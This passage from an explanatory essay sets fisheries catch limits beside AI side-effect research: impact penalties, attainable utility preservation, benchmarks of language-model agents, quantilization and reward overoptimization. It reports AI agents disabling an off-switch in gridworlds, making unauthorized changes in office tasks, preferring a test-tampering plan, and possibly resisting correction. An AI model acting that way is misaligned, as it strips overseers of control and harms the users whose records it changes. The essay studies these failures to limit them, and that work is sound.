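The 75-tonne cap suits the slow species only while there are at least 500 tonnes of it. If it had already fallen to 200 tonnes, it would add 48 tonnes a year, and a fleet that killed 75 would push it down further. The US limit on deaths of marine mammals in fisheries avoids this problem by rising and falling with the population:

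allowed deaths = minimum population × (maximum growth rate / 2) × recovery factor

The minimum population is a low-end estimate from the surveys. The recovery factor is at most 1, and it is lower for populations at risk. If the minimum population is 10,000 animals, the population can grow by 4% a year, and the recovery factor is 0.5, the limit is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 100 deaths a year, where 0.02 is half the growth rate.

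Half the maximum growth rate is also F_MSY in the Schaefer model. The formula therefore caps deaths of an animal that nobody is trying to catch at the rate managers aim for with a target stock. In that model, if fisheries killed exactly the allowed number every year and the count were accurate, a population with a recovery factor of 1 would settle at half its natural size, and one with a factor of 0.5 at three-quarters. For the slow fish at 200 tonnes, the formula with a factor of 1 allows 30 tonnes of deaths, and the stock still grows by 18 tonnes that year.

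The formula also lowers the limit when the population estimate is less certain. Suppose the best estimate for two whale populations is 12,000 animals each, but good surveys support a minimum of 10,000 for one and poor surveys support only 6,000 for the other. With the same growth rate and recovery factor as before, the limits are 100 and 60 deaths. Crews who want a higher limit therefore have a reason to support better surveys, which they would not have if the limit were set from the best estimate. The managers of northern cod set quotas from estimates that were much too high.

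### Closed areas

Closing an area to fishing protects everything in it that the gear would have hit, including animals nobody has counted. It can also shut a fleet out of healthy stocks. Both effects appear off the US West Coast, where the federal government declared the fishery for bottom-dwelling fish a disaster in 2000. Odell, Oken and Baskett (2026) describe in *The outcomes of integrating biological interactions into rebuilding plans* how managers put ten overfished species under rebuilding plans and closed large areas between California and Washington. Two decades later, only yelloweye rockfish was still under a plan. Managers cut quotas at the same time as they closed areas, so this success can't be attributed to the closures alone.

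Yelloweye live for up to 150 years, and half of them are still immature at 15. Lingcod, a predator on the same rocky reefs, matures within about five years and had recovered by 2005. Because the same gear catches both, the very low yelloweye quota has limited the catch of lingcod and other healthy species.

In simulations by Odell and colleagues, catching more lingcod delayed the recovery of yelloweye rockfish in every scenario, even though lingcod eat young rockfish. The simulations assumed that bycatch killed yelloweye at only 5% of the rate at which the fleet caught lingcod. At a lingcod fishing rate of 0.2, for example, bycatch would add 0.01 to a natural yelloweye death rate of 0.044, an increase of almost a quarter. A strict bycatch cap for a species like this is expensive for the fishery because the species can withstand so little bycatch. The model represents the two fish only loosely,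 and data on how many yelloweye lingcod eat are scarce.

The United Kingdom closed a fishery to protect predators rather than bycatch. Sandeels are small fish that many North Sea seabirds feed to their chicks. ICES had told the government that its yearly sandeel advice did not fully account for what predators need, so a fleet could stay within the advised catch and still leave the birds short of food. According to the UK Government's *Sandeel advice May 2025* (2025), ministers agreed in December 2023 to close English waters of the North Sea to sandeel fishing, starting on 26 March 2024. The Scottish government also closed all of its waters to sandeel fishing. The Fish Site reports that EU vessels, mainly Danish, had held 97% of the sandeel quota in UK waters, so foreign crews bore almost all of the direct cost.

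The EU challenged both closures under its post-Brexit trade agreement with the UK. In a unanimous ruling on 28 April 2025, the tribunal rejected the claims that the closures lacked a basis in the best available scientific advice and that they discriminated against EU boats (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *PCA Case No. 2024-45*, 2025). It also found that Scotland had adequately considered whether the benefits of its closure justified the costs, as proportionality required. The English closure failed on proportionality, which put the UK in breach of its duty to give EU boats full access to those waters.

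Each side emphasized the part of the ruling that suited it. The UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report* called the English failing a procedural error and stated that nothing in the ruling obliged the UK to reopen the waters. The European Commission's account, carried by EU Reporter (2025), emphasized the breach and the duty to comply immediately. Ministers then reconsidered the decision. On 19 May, nine days before the tribunal's deadline, they decided to keep English waters closed, according to advice the UK Government (2025) later published.

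The tribunal ruled on how the governments had reached their decisions, so it did not have to find that seabirds would recover. Their recovery remains uncertain, since research on forage fish supports closures near breeding sites better than cuts in the total catch. The case is stronger evidence about what a limit needs politically. Although the science behind the English closure held up, the closure was legally weak because ministers had not properly weighed the harm to people who would lose access.

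### Penalizing an agent for changing the world

Developers can put similar limits on AI agents. When Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, the effect was like closing an area to fishing. Restricting an agent's tools is closer to requiring selective gear. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software, that can mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The protocol treats these labels as advice, so agents can ignore them. Other safeguards give each tool call only the access it needs, or block calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

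All of these depend on somebody knowing which tools or places are dangerous. An impact measure is more ambitious. It subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for changing the world, whatever the change is:

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the distance between them, and β is the weight on that distance. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prefer a penalty to a ban on irreversible changes because a ban would stop a robot from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the few seconds a robot would save by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs doesn't outweigh the value of the omelette.

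Their measure, relative reachability, asks how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, ranging from 0 if it can't to 1 if it can get there instantly. Suppose a room has 10 squares where a robot can stand and two vases, each either whole or broken, which makes 40 states. If reachability ignores travel time, breaking one vase makes 20 states permanently unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both makes 30 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. An older measure was based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline. It gave the maximum penalty for breaking the first vase, so breaking the second added no further penalty.

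Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, much as an average over the seabed weights mud and coral equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that designers could give more weight to the states people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but that would require specifying some of what matters.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. They gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task and penalized it for changing how well it could pursue them:

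R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and an idle agent could earn 10 points on each. An action that leaves it able to earn 10 on one and 4 on the other changes the total by 6 out of 20. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues normally used, the agent loses 0.2 from its task reward.

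The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects someone to switch it off can greatly increase its future options by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. However, penalizing gains also discourages those that people would welcome.

Both teams tested their measures in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects, even though the goals contained no information about what people wanted. This seems to be because breaking something tends to interfere with many goals at once. But when λ was above 1, the agent never completed its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and removed every other opportunity. One version of the agent also disabled its off-switch, because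 it compared its options only one step ahead and most of the effect came later.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of possible states, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged was impractical beyond gridworlds.

### Two arguments for limiting impact

The theoretical case does not depend on those small tests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a restriction to their model of the human and the robot: the robot must leave every omitted attribute at its starting value. Write s_J for the attributes in the proxy, s_K for the omitted ones, and s_K⁰ for the omitted ones' starting values. Let the proxy be the human's utility with the omitted attributes fixed at the start:

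Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁰)

The proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can visit (their Proposition 2). The proof is a substitution, because s_K always equals s_K⁰. Any gain in the proxy is therefore an equal gain in true utility, however hard the robot optimizes.

The guarantee can bring very little benefit, as the website from the previous section illustrates. At its starting point, diversity and well-being already used 98 of the 100 units of resources. If the robot may not touch them, it can do no better than leave revenue and engagement quality at 1 each. Utility stays at 16, although the best possible state has a utility of 20. A strict rule against side effects has the same result in the fishery. With unselective nets, the only way to keep the slow species at 1,000 tonnes is not to fish. A bycatch cap allows some fishing because it permits some harm.

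Proposition 2 also requires the designer to value the included attributes correctly and the robot to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described this second requirement as fundamentally difficult and expected it to remain hard to meet reliably.

The other argument is that the objective might be corrected later. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), points out that a correction is futile if the agent has already destroyed what was needed to achieve the right objective. A government that decides it cares about barndoor skates can let them recover only if they aren't already extinct.

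Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turned this into a game. The designer has a true goal, but the agent at first knows only a range of possible goals and how likely each one is. At some later time the designer reveals the true goal, and the agent pursues it from then on. Their Theorem 2.7 shows that the agent's best policy before the correction balances two things: the average reward it collects in the meantime, and its ability to do well on the whole range of goals once it learns which is right. If the designer has the same probability p of revealing the goal at each step, the agent should act as if its reward for being in state s were

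R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*_R(s)]

with future rewards discounted by an extra factor of 1 − p for each step. E takes the average over possible goals, and V*_R(s) is the most the agent could earn from s if the goal turned out to be R.

Suppose a robot can save time worth 1 point by breaking a vase, and there is a 20% chance that its owner will turn out to value the vase at 10 points. Leaving aside discounting, breaking the vase gains 1 point and loses 2 on average, so the robot should walk around it, even without knowing whether the vase matters. If the chance were 5%, the average loss would be half a point, and the robot should break the vase.

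But someone still has to specify the range of possible goals. If none of them involves vases, the robot will break the vase, so the omission remains, only now in the list of possible objectives instead of the objective itself. Random goals may help, as they did in the gridworlds.

A second weakness, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theorem assumes the timing of the correction doesn't depend on what the agent does. An agent that acts to keep its options open might prevent people from correcting it, since a correction could remove some of those options. Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in attainable utility to discourage this, but the objective in the theorem rewards them.

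Even so, the result ties the size of the penalty to how soon the designer expects to correct the agent. In another form of the solution, which resembles attainable utility preservation, the weight on lost ability is p/(1 − p). If the designer expects the correction in about ten steps, p is 0.1 and the weight is 0.11. If the designer expects it in about two steps, the weight is 1. If no correction will ever come, the weight is zero and the agent might as well maximize the average.

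### Tests on language-model agents

Agents built on language models cause side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which 11 models each made one attempt at 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A typical task asked the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. If the agent replied but also commented on a linked internal ticket, it had completed the task and made an unauthorized change.

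Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The models had instructions to ask first in these cases, but they acted anyway in 38.8% of runs. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The rate over all tasks ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two completed similar shares of their tasks. The best current models are newer than these, so current rates may differ.

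For each task, the test's designers wrote down the changes the user had authorized, and a program counted any other change as a violation, whether or not it did harm. This is not an impact measure, and it avoids having to list everything an agent might damage. It works for small office tasks but would be harder for an open-ended project, where nobody knows at the start which changes the work will require. Counting is easier than at sea because software recorded every action the agents took, while a dead skate thrown overboard goes unrecorded unless an observer sees it.

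Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, did test a penalty, which they modeled on attainable utility preservation. Computing the best achievable reward on many auxiliary goals is impractical for a language-model agent, so they replaced those values with scores from other models. Each overseer i gives an action a score q_i. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious baseline action a₀:

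Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

The agent picks the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own rating of the action. After each step, a controller changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm that just occurred, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets how quickly λ changes. If α is 0.15 and η is 0.1, a step with one violation raises λ by 0.085 and a clean step lowers it by 0.015, so λ stays level on average when 15% of steps contain a violation. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm converges to α or below if the baseline action is harmless, the overseers can tell other actions apart from it, and the controller receives ℓ after each step.

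They tried it on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible actions, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as overseers. The table gives averages from ten 100-step runs of one game.

| Rule for choosing actions | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Penalty, 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 |
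| Penalty, 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Penalty, 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest limit removed about two-fifths of the violations with no measurable loss of reward, while the strictest reduced the reward by about a quarter. Ten runs of a game is a small sample, and the rewards varied widely between runs. The 0% in the last row is true by definition, because the researchers counted only violations that a safer choice would have avoided. Sonnet also counted the violations, in separate calls, so anything it tended to overlook as a player could also have affected the count.

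The overseers were assigned to harm prevention, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, so the designers had named what they wanted to protect. The controller held the counted violations to a fixed rate. This makes the method closer to a bycatch cap than to the original impact measures, which were supposed to work without such a list. The experiment is encouraging evidence that a penalty can limit known kinds of harm by a language-model agent, but it provides no evidence about harms that none of the overseers was looking for. Overman and Bayati also caution that controlling a long-run rate is a poor defense against rare catastrophes. A fishery wouldn't use a yearly average to protect the last breeding colony of a seabird for the same reason.

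A fishery limit protects only the animals it lists. Managers can set a precise limit, such as 100 dead porpoises, because biologists know what a porpoise is, roughly how many there are and how fast they breed. An impact measure could in principle protect unlisted animals too, but it would also penalize many changes that nobody minds. The designer then has to lower the penalty until the agent becomes useful again, without knowing which protections this removes.

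### Compared with what?

Every impact measure needs a baseline, and early researchers found problems with the obvious choices. One such choice is the state of the world when the agent starts. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent took the dish off the belt to keep the customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible.

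Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a vase toward a drop, and the agent earned a reward for lifting it off. In several versions of the test, the agent collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt and let it break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems, but it can miss damage when doing nothing would be worse. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so spilling coffee doesn't count as damage by comparison.

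Unfished biomass, K, is also a baseline of this kind. Where people have fished for centuries, managers are tempted to replace it with the earliest data they have. In 1995 Daniel Pauly named the result the shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation of fisheries scientists treats the sea it first saw as normal and measures later losses from there.

The barndoor skate shows how large the error can be. A biologist who knew only the survey results from 1969 to 1998 could have set a limit that kept the skate at its highest level in those years and considered it fully protected, even though that level was less than 5% of the 1963 figure. Even the 1963 figure came after boats had fished those grounds for a long time.

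An agent that uses its starting state as the baseline for measuring its impact has the same problem. If it starts work in a database where an earlier program has deleted half the customer records, it treats the damaged database as the state to preserve, and restoring the records may count as a side effect. A baseline that compares each action with doing nothing fails more gradually. The agent is penalized once for each thing it breaks, but from the next step the broken thing is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by repairing it. If several agents share the database, someone also has to work out which of them caused the damage.

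The marine mammal formula partly avoids the issue because it uses the current population and its growth rate, and doesn't require an estimate of how many whales there were before whaling. It limits deaths to a number that lets the population grow, whatever its current size. But setting the recovery factor still requires judging whether a population is depleted, which takes some idea of its past size. Developers can record the original state more easily than fisheries scientists could, because they can copy a database before an agent touches it, whereas trawl surveys began after trawling was already under way.

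## Fishing below the maximum, and optimizing less hard

Unlike a bycatch cap, fishing less also helps species that nobody has listed, and near the maximum it costs very little catch.

### The flat top of the yield curve

In the Schaefer model, a fleet that fishes at a fraction x of F_MSY lands a fraction x(2 − x) of MSY. It therefore gives up (1 − x)² of MSY, the square of the fractional cut in its fishing rate. A 10% cut reduces the catch by 1%, and a 20% cut reduces it by 4%.

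The table applies equal cuts to the three species from the bycatch example, which share the same nets.

| Fishing rate (% of the target's F_MSY) | Target catch (tonnes a year) | Target biomass (tonnes) | Species with r = 0.5 (tonnes) | Species with r = 0.3 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| 80 | 192 | 600 | 360 | 0 |
| 60 | 168 | 700 | 520 | 200 |
| 40 | 128 | 800 | 680 | 467 |

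The first cut reduces the catch by 8 tonnes, the second by 24 and the third by 40. Each adds 160 tonnes of the species with r = 0.5, so the first cut achieves the same gain for that species with a much smaller loss of catch. The seabed also benefits in proportion to the cut. If fishing at F_MSY meant one trawl pass a year, cutting fishing by a fifth would raise the status of the sponge in the earlier example from 0.43 to 0.55.

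Reducing fishing to 80% of F_MSY gives up the least catch, but it doesn't save the slowest-growing species, which is in the most danger. The fishing rate is then 0.32, still above the species' growth rate of 0.3, so the species still dies out. It declines more slowly, with 71 tonnes left after thirty years instead of 13, which gives managers more time to notice. At 60% of F_MSY it survives, but at only 20% of its unfished biomass.

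The fleet would land the same 192 tonnes at 80% of F_MSY as at 120%, so the catch alone gives a manager no reason to choose the lower rate, but costs do. Suppose fishing at F_MSY costs half of what the catch sells for, and costs rise in proportion to the fishing rate. Profit then peaks at a rate of 0.3, where it is 12.5% higher than at F_MSY. Pauly and Froese note that Australia requires its managers to aim for the most profitable level of fishing. They also reproduce a curve that Sidney Holt sent to the European Commission in 2015, which shows that fishing at about 60% of F_MSY yields 95% of the maximum catch, compared with 84% in the Schaefer model. Unlike the Schaefer model, Holt's follows the growth and death of individual fish, so the estimated loss of catch from fishing below F_MSY depends partly on the model used.

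It also depends on what eats the fish that the fleet leaves behind. In the earlier predator example, the prey settles at 300 tonnes whether the fleet fishes it at 0.4 or at 0.32, because predators eat the extra fish. The catch curve therefore has no flat top, and a 20% cut in fishing lowers the catch by 20%, from 120 tonnes to 96, while the predators rise from 29% of their unfished biomass to 43%. Real fisheries probably fall between the two models.

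### MSY as a limit

A manager who treats MSY as a target tries to hold the stock at B_MSY. Pauly and Froese point out that even a successful manager would then have a 50% chance of finding the stock below that level. They argue for treating MSY as a limit, which means aiming for a lower fishing rate so that ordinary errors don't push the stock past it. They say most fisheries scientists share this view, and that it is part of a 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks and the EU's 2013 fisheries policy.

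Suppose a survey overestimates the example stock by 25%. A quota meant to impose a fishing rate of 0.4 imposes 0.5, and if the error persists the stock settles at 375 tonnes. A quota meant to impose 0.32 imposes only 0.4, which is F_MSY.

Pauly and Froese propose rebuilding the main commercial stocks to about 60% of their unfished biomass and keeping forage fish above that level, although how much predators gain from extra forage fish is disputed. In the Schaefer model, fishing at 80% of F_MSY leaves a stock at 60% of its unfished biomass.

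### The Antarctic krill rule

Krill are small, shrimp-like animals that penguins, seals and whales eat in huge quantities. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose members are 26 countries and the European Union, manages the fishery for them. Its founding treaty requires it to protect the animals that depend on krill as well as the krill. It calculates a catch limit in five steps, which CCAMLR (2025) sets out in a review of its krill management:

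1. Scientists simulate the krill population over 20 years of fishing, many times, drawing the starting biomass and the supply of young krill at random from plausible ranges.
2. They find the harvest rate that gives the spawning biomass a 10% chance of falling below 20% of its unfished median during those years.
3. They find the harvest rate that leaves the median spawning biomass at 75% of its unfished level after 20 years.
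4. They choose the lower of the two rates.
5. They multiply it by the biomass that surveys have found.

Step 2 guards against a run of bad years. Step 3 leaves more krill for predators than an MSY target would, since 75% is halfway between an unfished stock and the Schaefer model's B_MSY. With about 60.3 million tonnes of krill in the southwest Atlantic, the rule allows a catch of 5.61 million tonnes a year, or roughly 9% of the stock.

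The rule has weaknesses. Krill numbers vary so much that the chance of falling below 20% may exceed 10% even without fishing, as CCAMLR's scientists noted in 2010. No harvest rate could then pass step 2. Trathan, Friedlaender and colleagues add in *The fishery for Antarctic krill* that nobody has tested the rule empirically.

In practice, CCAMLR caps the catch at a much cruder limit of 620,000 tonnes, about 1% of the estimated biomass, until its members agree on how to divide the full calculated limit among smaller areas. It set this "trigger level" by adding up the largest past catch in each part of the region. Trathan and colleagues say the figure has little scientific basis. The calculated limit rose from 1.5 million tonnes in 1991 to 5.61 million in 2010, but the trigger level did not change.

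### One total for many places

A limit on the total catch does not control where the fleet takes it. Suppose a region holds ten separate krill populations of 100 tonnes each, all with a growth rate of 0.8, and the fleet may take 40 tonnes a year, or 4% of the total. If the fleet spreads its catch evenly, every population stays at about 95% of its unfished size. But no single population can sustain a catch of more than 20 tonnes a year, so a fleet that takes all 40 from one bay will wipe out the krill there, even though the regional total would still be at 90% of its unfished size.

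Pauly and Froese make this criticism of the krill fishery, whose defenders compare its catch with all the krill in Antarctica. They point out that births and deaths happen in local populations. They say the same mistake did serious harm to orange roughy, a deep-sea fish. Managers added together the populations on separate underwater mountains and calculated one MSY for all of them. Many of the spawning groups collapsed, but the managers had also set low biomass targets.

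Krill may be less vulnerable than orange roughy if currents bring in replacements. Some CCAMLR members cite the connections between areas as a reason to manage the whole region together. Trathan and colleagues list the identity and movement of krill stocks among the topics that still need study. But even where new krill do arrive, they may come too late for penguins feeding chicks, which need food near their nests every week.

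From 2009 CCAMLR also capped the catch in each subarea. The caps added up to more than 620,000 tonnes, to give the fleet some choice of where to fish. They expired at the end of the 2024 season, after China and Russia blocked their renewal, according to *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026). CCAMLR decides by consensus, so a single objection was enough to let the caps expire. The table uses CCAMLR's official catch figures, in tonnes.

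| Area | Cap until 2024 | Catch in 2024 | Catch in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Peninsula | 155,000 | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| South Orkney Islands | 279,000 | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| South Georgia | 279,000 | 156,920 | 5,022 |
| Whole region | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

The total rose by a quarter, but the catch around the Antarctic Peninsula more than doubled. In 2025 the fishery reached the trigger level for the first time and closed on 1 August, four months early. In 2026 it closed on 12 August, according to The Fish Site's *Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026* (2026).

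The industry presents the closures as proof that the system works, and some evidence supports this. Nearly 90% of the 2026 catch around the Peninsula came after 1 April, outside the penguin breeding season. In 2025 the share was 86%, according to official monthly figures. Since 2019 companies have kept their boats out of buffer zones around penguin colonies for part of the year. In its latest world report, FAO praised the Antarctic fisheries and rated every stock it assessed there as sustainable.

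That rating compares krill with the level that can produce its own MSY, so it is of little use for detecting local shortages. CCAMLR's Scientific Committee called the concentration of fishing "not precautionary," Fish Focus reports. The catch figures show that the fleet has concentrated, but not whether this has harmed predators, and CCAMLR's monitoring may not be able to determine that either. It does not cover whales, which are recovering and eat a lot of krill, and in 2003 the commission accepted that it would probably be unable to separate the effects of fishing from those of the environment.

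CCAMLR's 2026 meeting ended on 30 October without agreement on krill rules (Karim, 2026, *Growing Movement Boycotts Krill Products as CCAMLR Fails to Protect Antarctic Ecosystems*). China and Norway want a new system that would raise the catch and create a protected area (De Augustinis, 2026, *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*). Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) reports that key members will meet before the 2027 session to work on both. Until members agree, the crude total is the only binding limit on the krill catch, and the whole catch can come from one place.

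### Would good single-species management be enough?

Pauly and Froese think that MSY, applied correctly and as a limit, would achieve much of what people want from ecosystem-based management. A stock at 60% of its unfished biomass can fill a role as predator and prey much closer to its role in an unfished sea than a stock at 30–40% can. They also think many ecosystem models need too much data and are too loosely tied to it. They used to criticize MSY, but changed their minds after Schaefer's model was fitted to hundreds of stocks with newer statistical methods. The good fit is a reason to trust the model's estimates of the target stock, but it is not evidence about the species the model leaves out.

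Hilborn (2011), in *Future directions in ecosystem based fisheries management*, asks what could still go wrong if an agency managed every stock perfectly for its single-species yield. Hilborn lists bycatch, the loss of predators and prey, damage to the seabed, and breaches of laws such as the US Endangered Species Act, and concludes that good single-species management would be a major step forward but not sufficient.

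The two positions are closer than they sound. Hilborn's core program first keeps fishing rates at or below F_MSY, then adds controls on bycatch and destructive gear. Hilborn doubts that managers are ready to run fisheries from models of whole food webs, since monitoring everything in an ecosystem could cost tens to hundreds of times more than assessing single stocks. Hilborn also expects managers to lower fishing rates on all species below the levels that produce MSY.

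An ecosystem model that Hilborn reproduces supports this shared ground. In the model, the total catch stays near its maximum over a wide range of fishing rates, but far fewer species collapse at the lower rates in that range. This is one argument for capping the catch of a whole ecosystem, as managers do in the Bering Sea. But the model also suggests that protecting every stock from depletion would mean giving up a large part of the catch. Hilborn complains that no law specifies how much catch a country should give up, or how many depleted stocks it should accept.

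Hilborn has the better argument on whether separate protections are necessary. If managers hold the example stock at the 60% that Pauly and Froese recommend, the slowest species in the same nets still dies out. Saving it by restraint alone means giving up a large share of the catch, whereas selective gear that let half of the slow fish escape would keep them at 500 tonnes for a loss of 12 tonnes a year. Restraint sacrifices the least catch when protecting things nobody has identified, but a targeted rule usually sacrifices less when managers already know a species is in trouble.

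### Limiting how hard an AI system optimizes

Optimization pressure is how hard a system searches for actions that score well on its objective, and it is roughly analogous to the fishing rate. Marklund and colleagues describe two common ways to limit it. Developers can penalize a system for moving away from a base policy, an earlier way of behaving that they consider safe. They often do this with language models, using the model from before it trained on the proxy as the base policy. Or they can stop training early, before the system has learned to exploit everything in its environment that raises the score. Both methods also limit how useful the system can become.

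Jessica Taylor proposed a third method, quantilization, in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a base policy might take by their proxy scores, then chooses at random from the top fraction q. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to pick any of 1,000 plans for fixing some software. For 999 of them, the proxy score equals the true value, and the values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The last plan tampers with the tests and gets the highest proxy score, but its true value is −100.

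| How the agent chooses | Chance of the harmful plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| At random from the top 50% | 0.2% | 7.3 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 8.4 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | −1.0 |
| The highest score | 100% | −100 |

Moderate optimization does much better than none, but full optimization is disastrous. Restraint also loses little here, because the honest plans in the top 10% average 9.5 out of 10.

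A quantilizer's expected harm is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times the base policy's, because it never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. With q at 10%, that factor is 10. Designers don't need to list the possible harms, but they do need a base policy that rarely causes them. The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step of a long task separately, because the factors multiply. Five steps at 10% can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base policy.

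A penalty on the overall distance from the base policy gives weaker protection. Choosing from the top 10% moves the agent 3.3 bits from the base policy by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier section on formal models. A different policy at the same distance could choose the harmful plan 43% of the time, and the agent would prefer that policy if the plan's score were high enough. The krill fishery's trigger level has a similar weakness, because it limits the total catch but lets the fleet take all of it from one place. A quantilizer's limit applies to each action separately, as the lapsed caps applied to each subarea.

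### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues prove a general result about moderate pressure, which they call Goldilocks' Law (their Theorem 3). The agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − d_KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is an even mixture of the uninformed policies that earn V₀, the higher of the two baselines in the definition of catastrophe. The optimization pressure is λ. At λ = 0 the agent follows P₀, and as λ grows it puts more weight on the policies in that mixture that score higher on the proxy.

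The theorem states that, however few bits of information the proxy may contain, some proxy and some λ above zero let the agent earn more than V₀. It requires only that some policies in P₀ might turn out better than others. At very low pressure, the change in true reward is roughly λ times the covariance between the proxy and the true reward across the policies in P₀. A proxy that tends to favor the better policies therefore helps at first, even if maximizing it would be catastrophic.

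The theorem doesn't give the right value of λ or the size of the benefit. It also shows only that a suitable proxy exists, which may not be the one a designer has. Suppose the harmful plan in the software example had a true value of −10,000. The base policy would average −5 and the top half of the plans −12.5, so any pressure would make things worse. The designer could not learn this from the proxy, because its scores would be unchanged.

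A fishery manager can estimate F_MSY from data on the target stock alone and then aim below it. An AI system's proxy score, however, may keep rising after the true value has begun to fall, so 80% of the maximum score may be well past the safe point.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this divergence in 2022. They let one large model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller proxy models on its ratings. They then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. As they increased the number of answers, the proxy score went on rising while the large model's score rose and then fell. The gain in that "true" score fitted the formula

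gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. This is a parabola, like the Schaefer yield curve, so an optimizer that goes 80% of the way to the peak gets 96% of the possible gain. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the curve had a somewhat different shape, and a penalty on distance from the base policy worked no better than stopping early.

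The experiment used a model in place of people, and today's systems are far more capable than the ones it tested. It could locate the peak only because it had unlimited access to the large model's true scores. Developers have to rely on human evaluation instead, which is slow and can miss the same harms that the proxy misses. The true score also began to fall later with larger proxy models, so a stopping point that suits one system may be too early or too late for the next.

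## Adding species and indicators to the objective

Managers can try to complete an incomplete objective as well as pursue it more gently. They have added the catches of other stocks, the food needs of a predator, and indexes that summarize a whole ecosystem. With each addition, they must decide how much of one thing to give up for another, a decision they could avoid with a single-species target.

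### Three meanings of MSY

Because stocks affect each other's catches, "MSY for every stock" can mean several things. Farcas and Rossberg (2016), in *Maximum sustainable yield from interacting fish stocks in an uncertain world*, define three objectives, all of which reduce to ordinary MSY for a stock that doesn't interact with others. Two of them use the Nash equilibrium from game theory, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own move.

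- **Nash Pressure:** Each stock has its own fleet, which chooses a fishing rate. No fleet can raise the lasting catch from its stock by changing its rate while the other fleets keep theirs.
- **Nash State:** Each stock has its own manager, who chooses how large the stock should be. No manager can raise the lasting catch from that stock by changing its size while the other stocks stay the same size.
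- **Total Yield:** The combined lasting catch from all the stocks is as large as possible.

Suppose two stocks share a food supply. Each has a growth rate of 0.8, which falls by 0.0008 for every tonne of its own biomass and by 0.0004 for every tonne of the other's. Either stock alone would settle at 1,000 tonnes, and together they settle at 667 tonnes each.

| Objective | Fishing rate on each stock | Biomass of each (tonnes) | Combined catch (tonnes a year) |
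|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Pressure | 0.27 | 444 | 237 |
| Nash State | 0.32 | 400 | 256 |
| Total Yield | 0.40 | 333 | 267 |

Under Nash Pressure, a fleet that fishes its stock harder leaves more food for the competing stock, which grows and reduces that stock further. Under Nash State, the competing stock stays the same size, so the fleet loses less by fishing harder. Under Total Yield, the competing stock's growth counts as a gain, because someone will catch those fish too.

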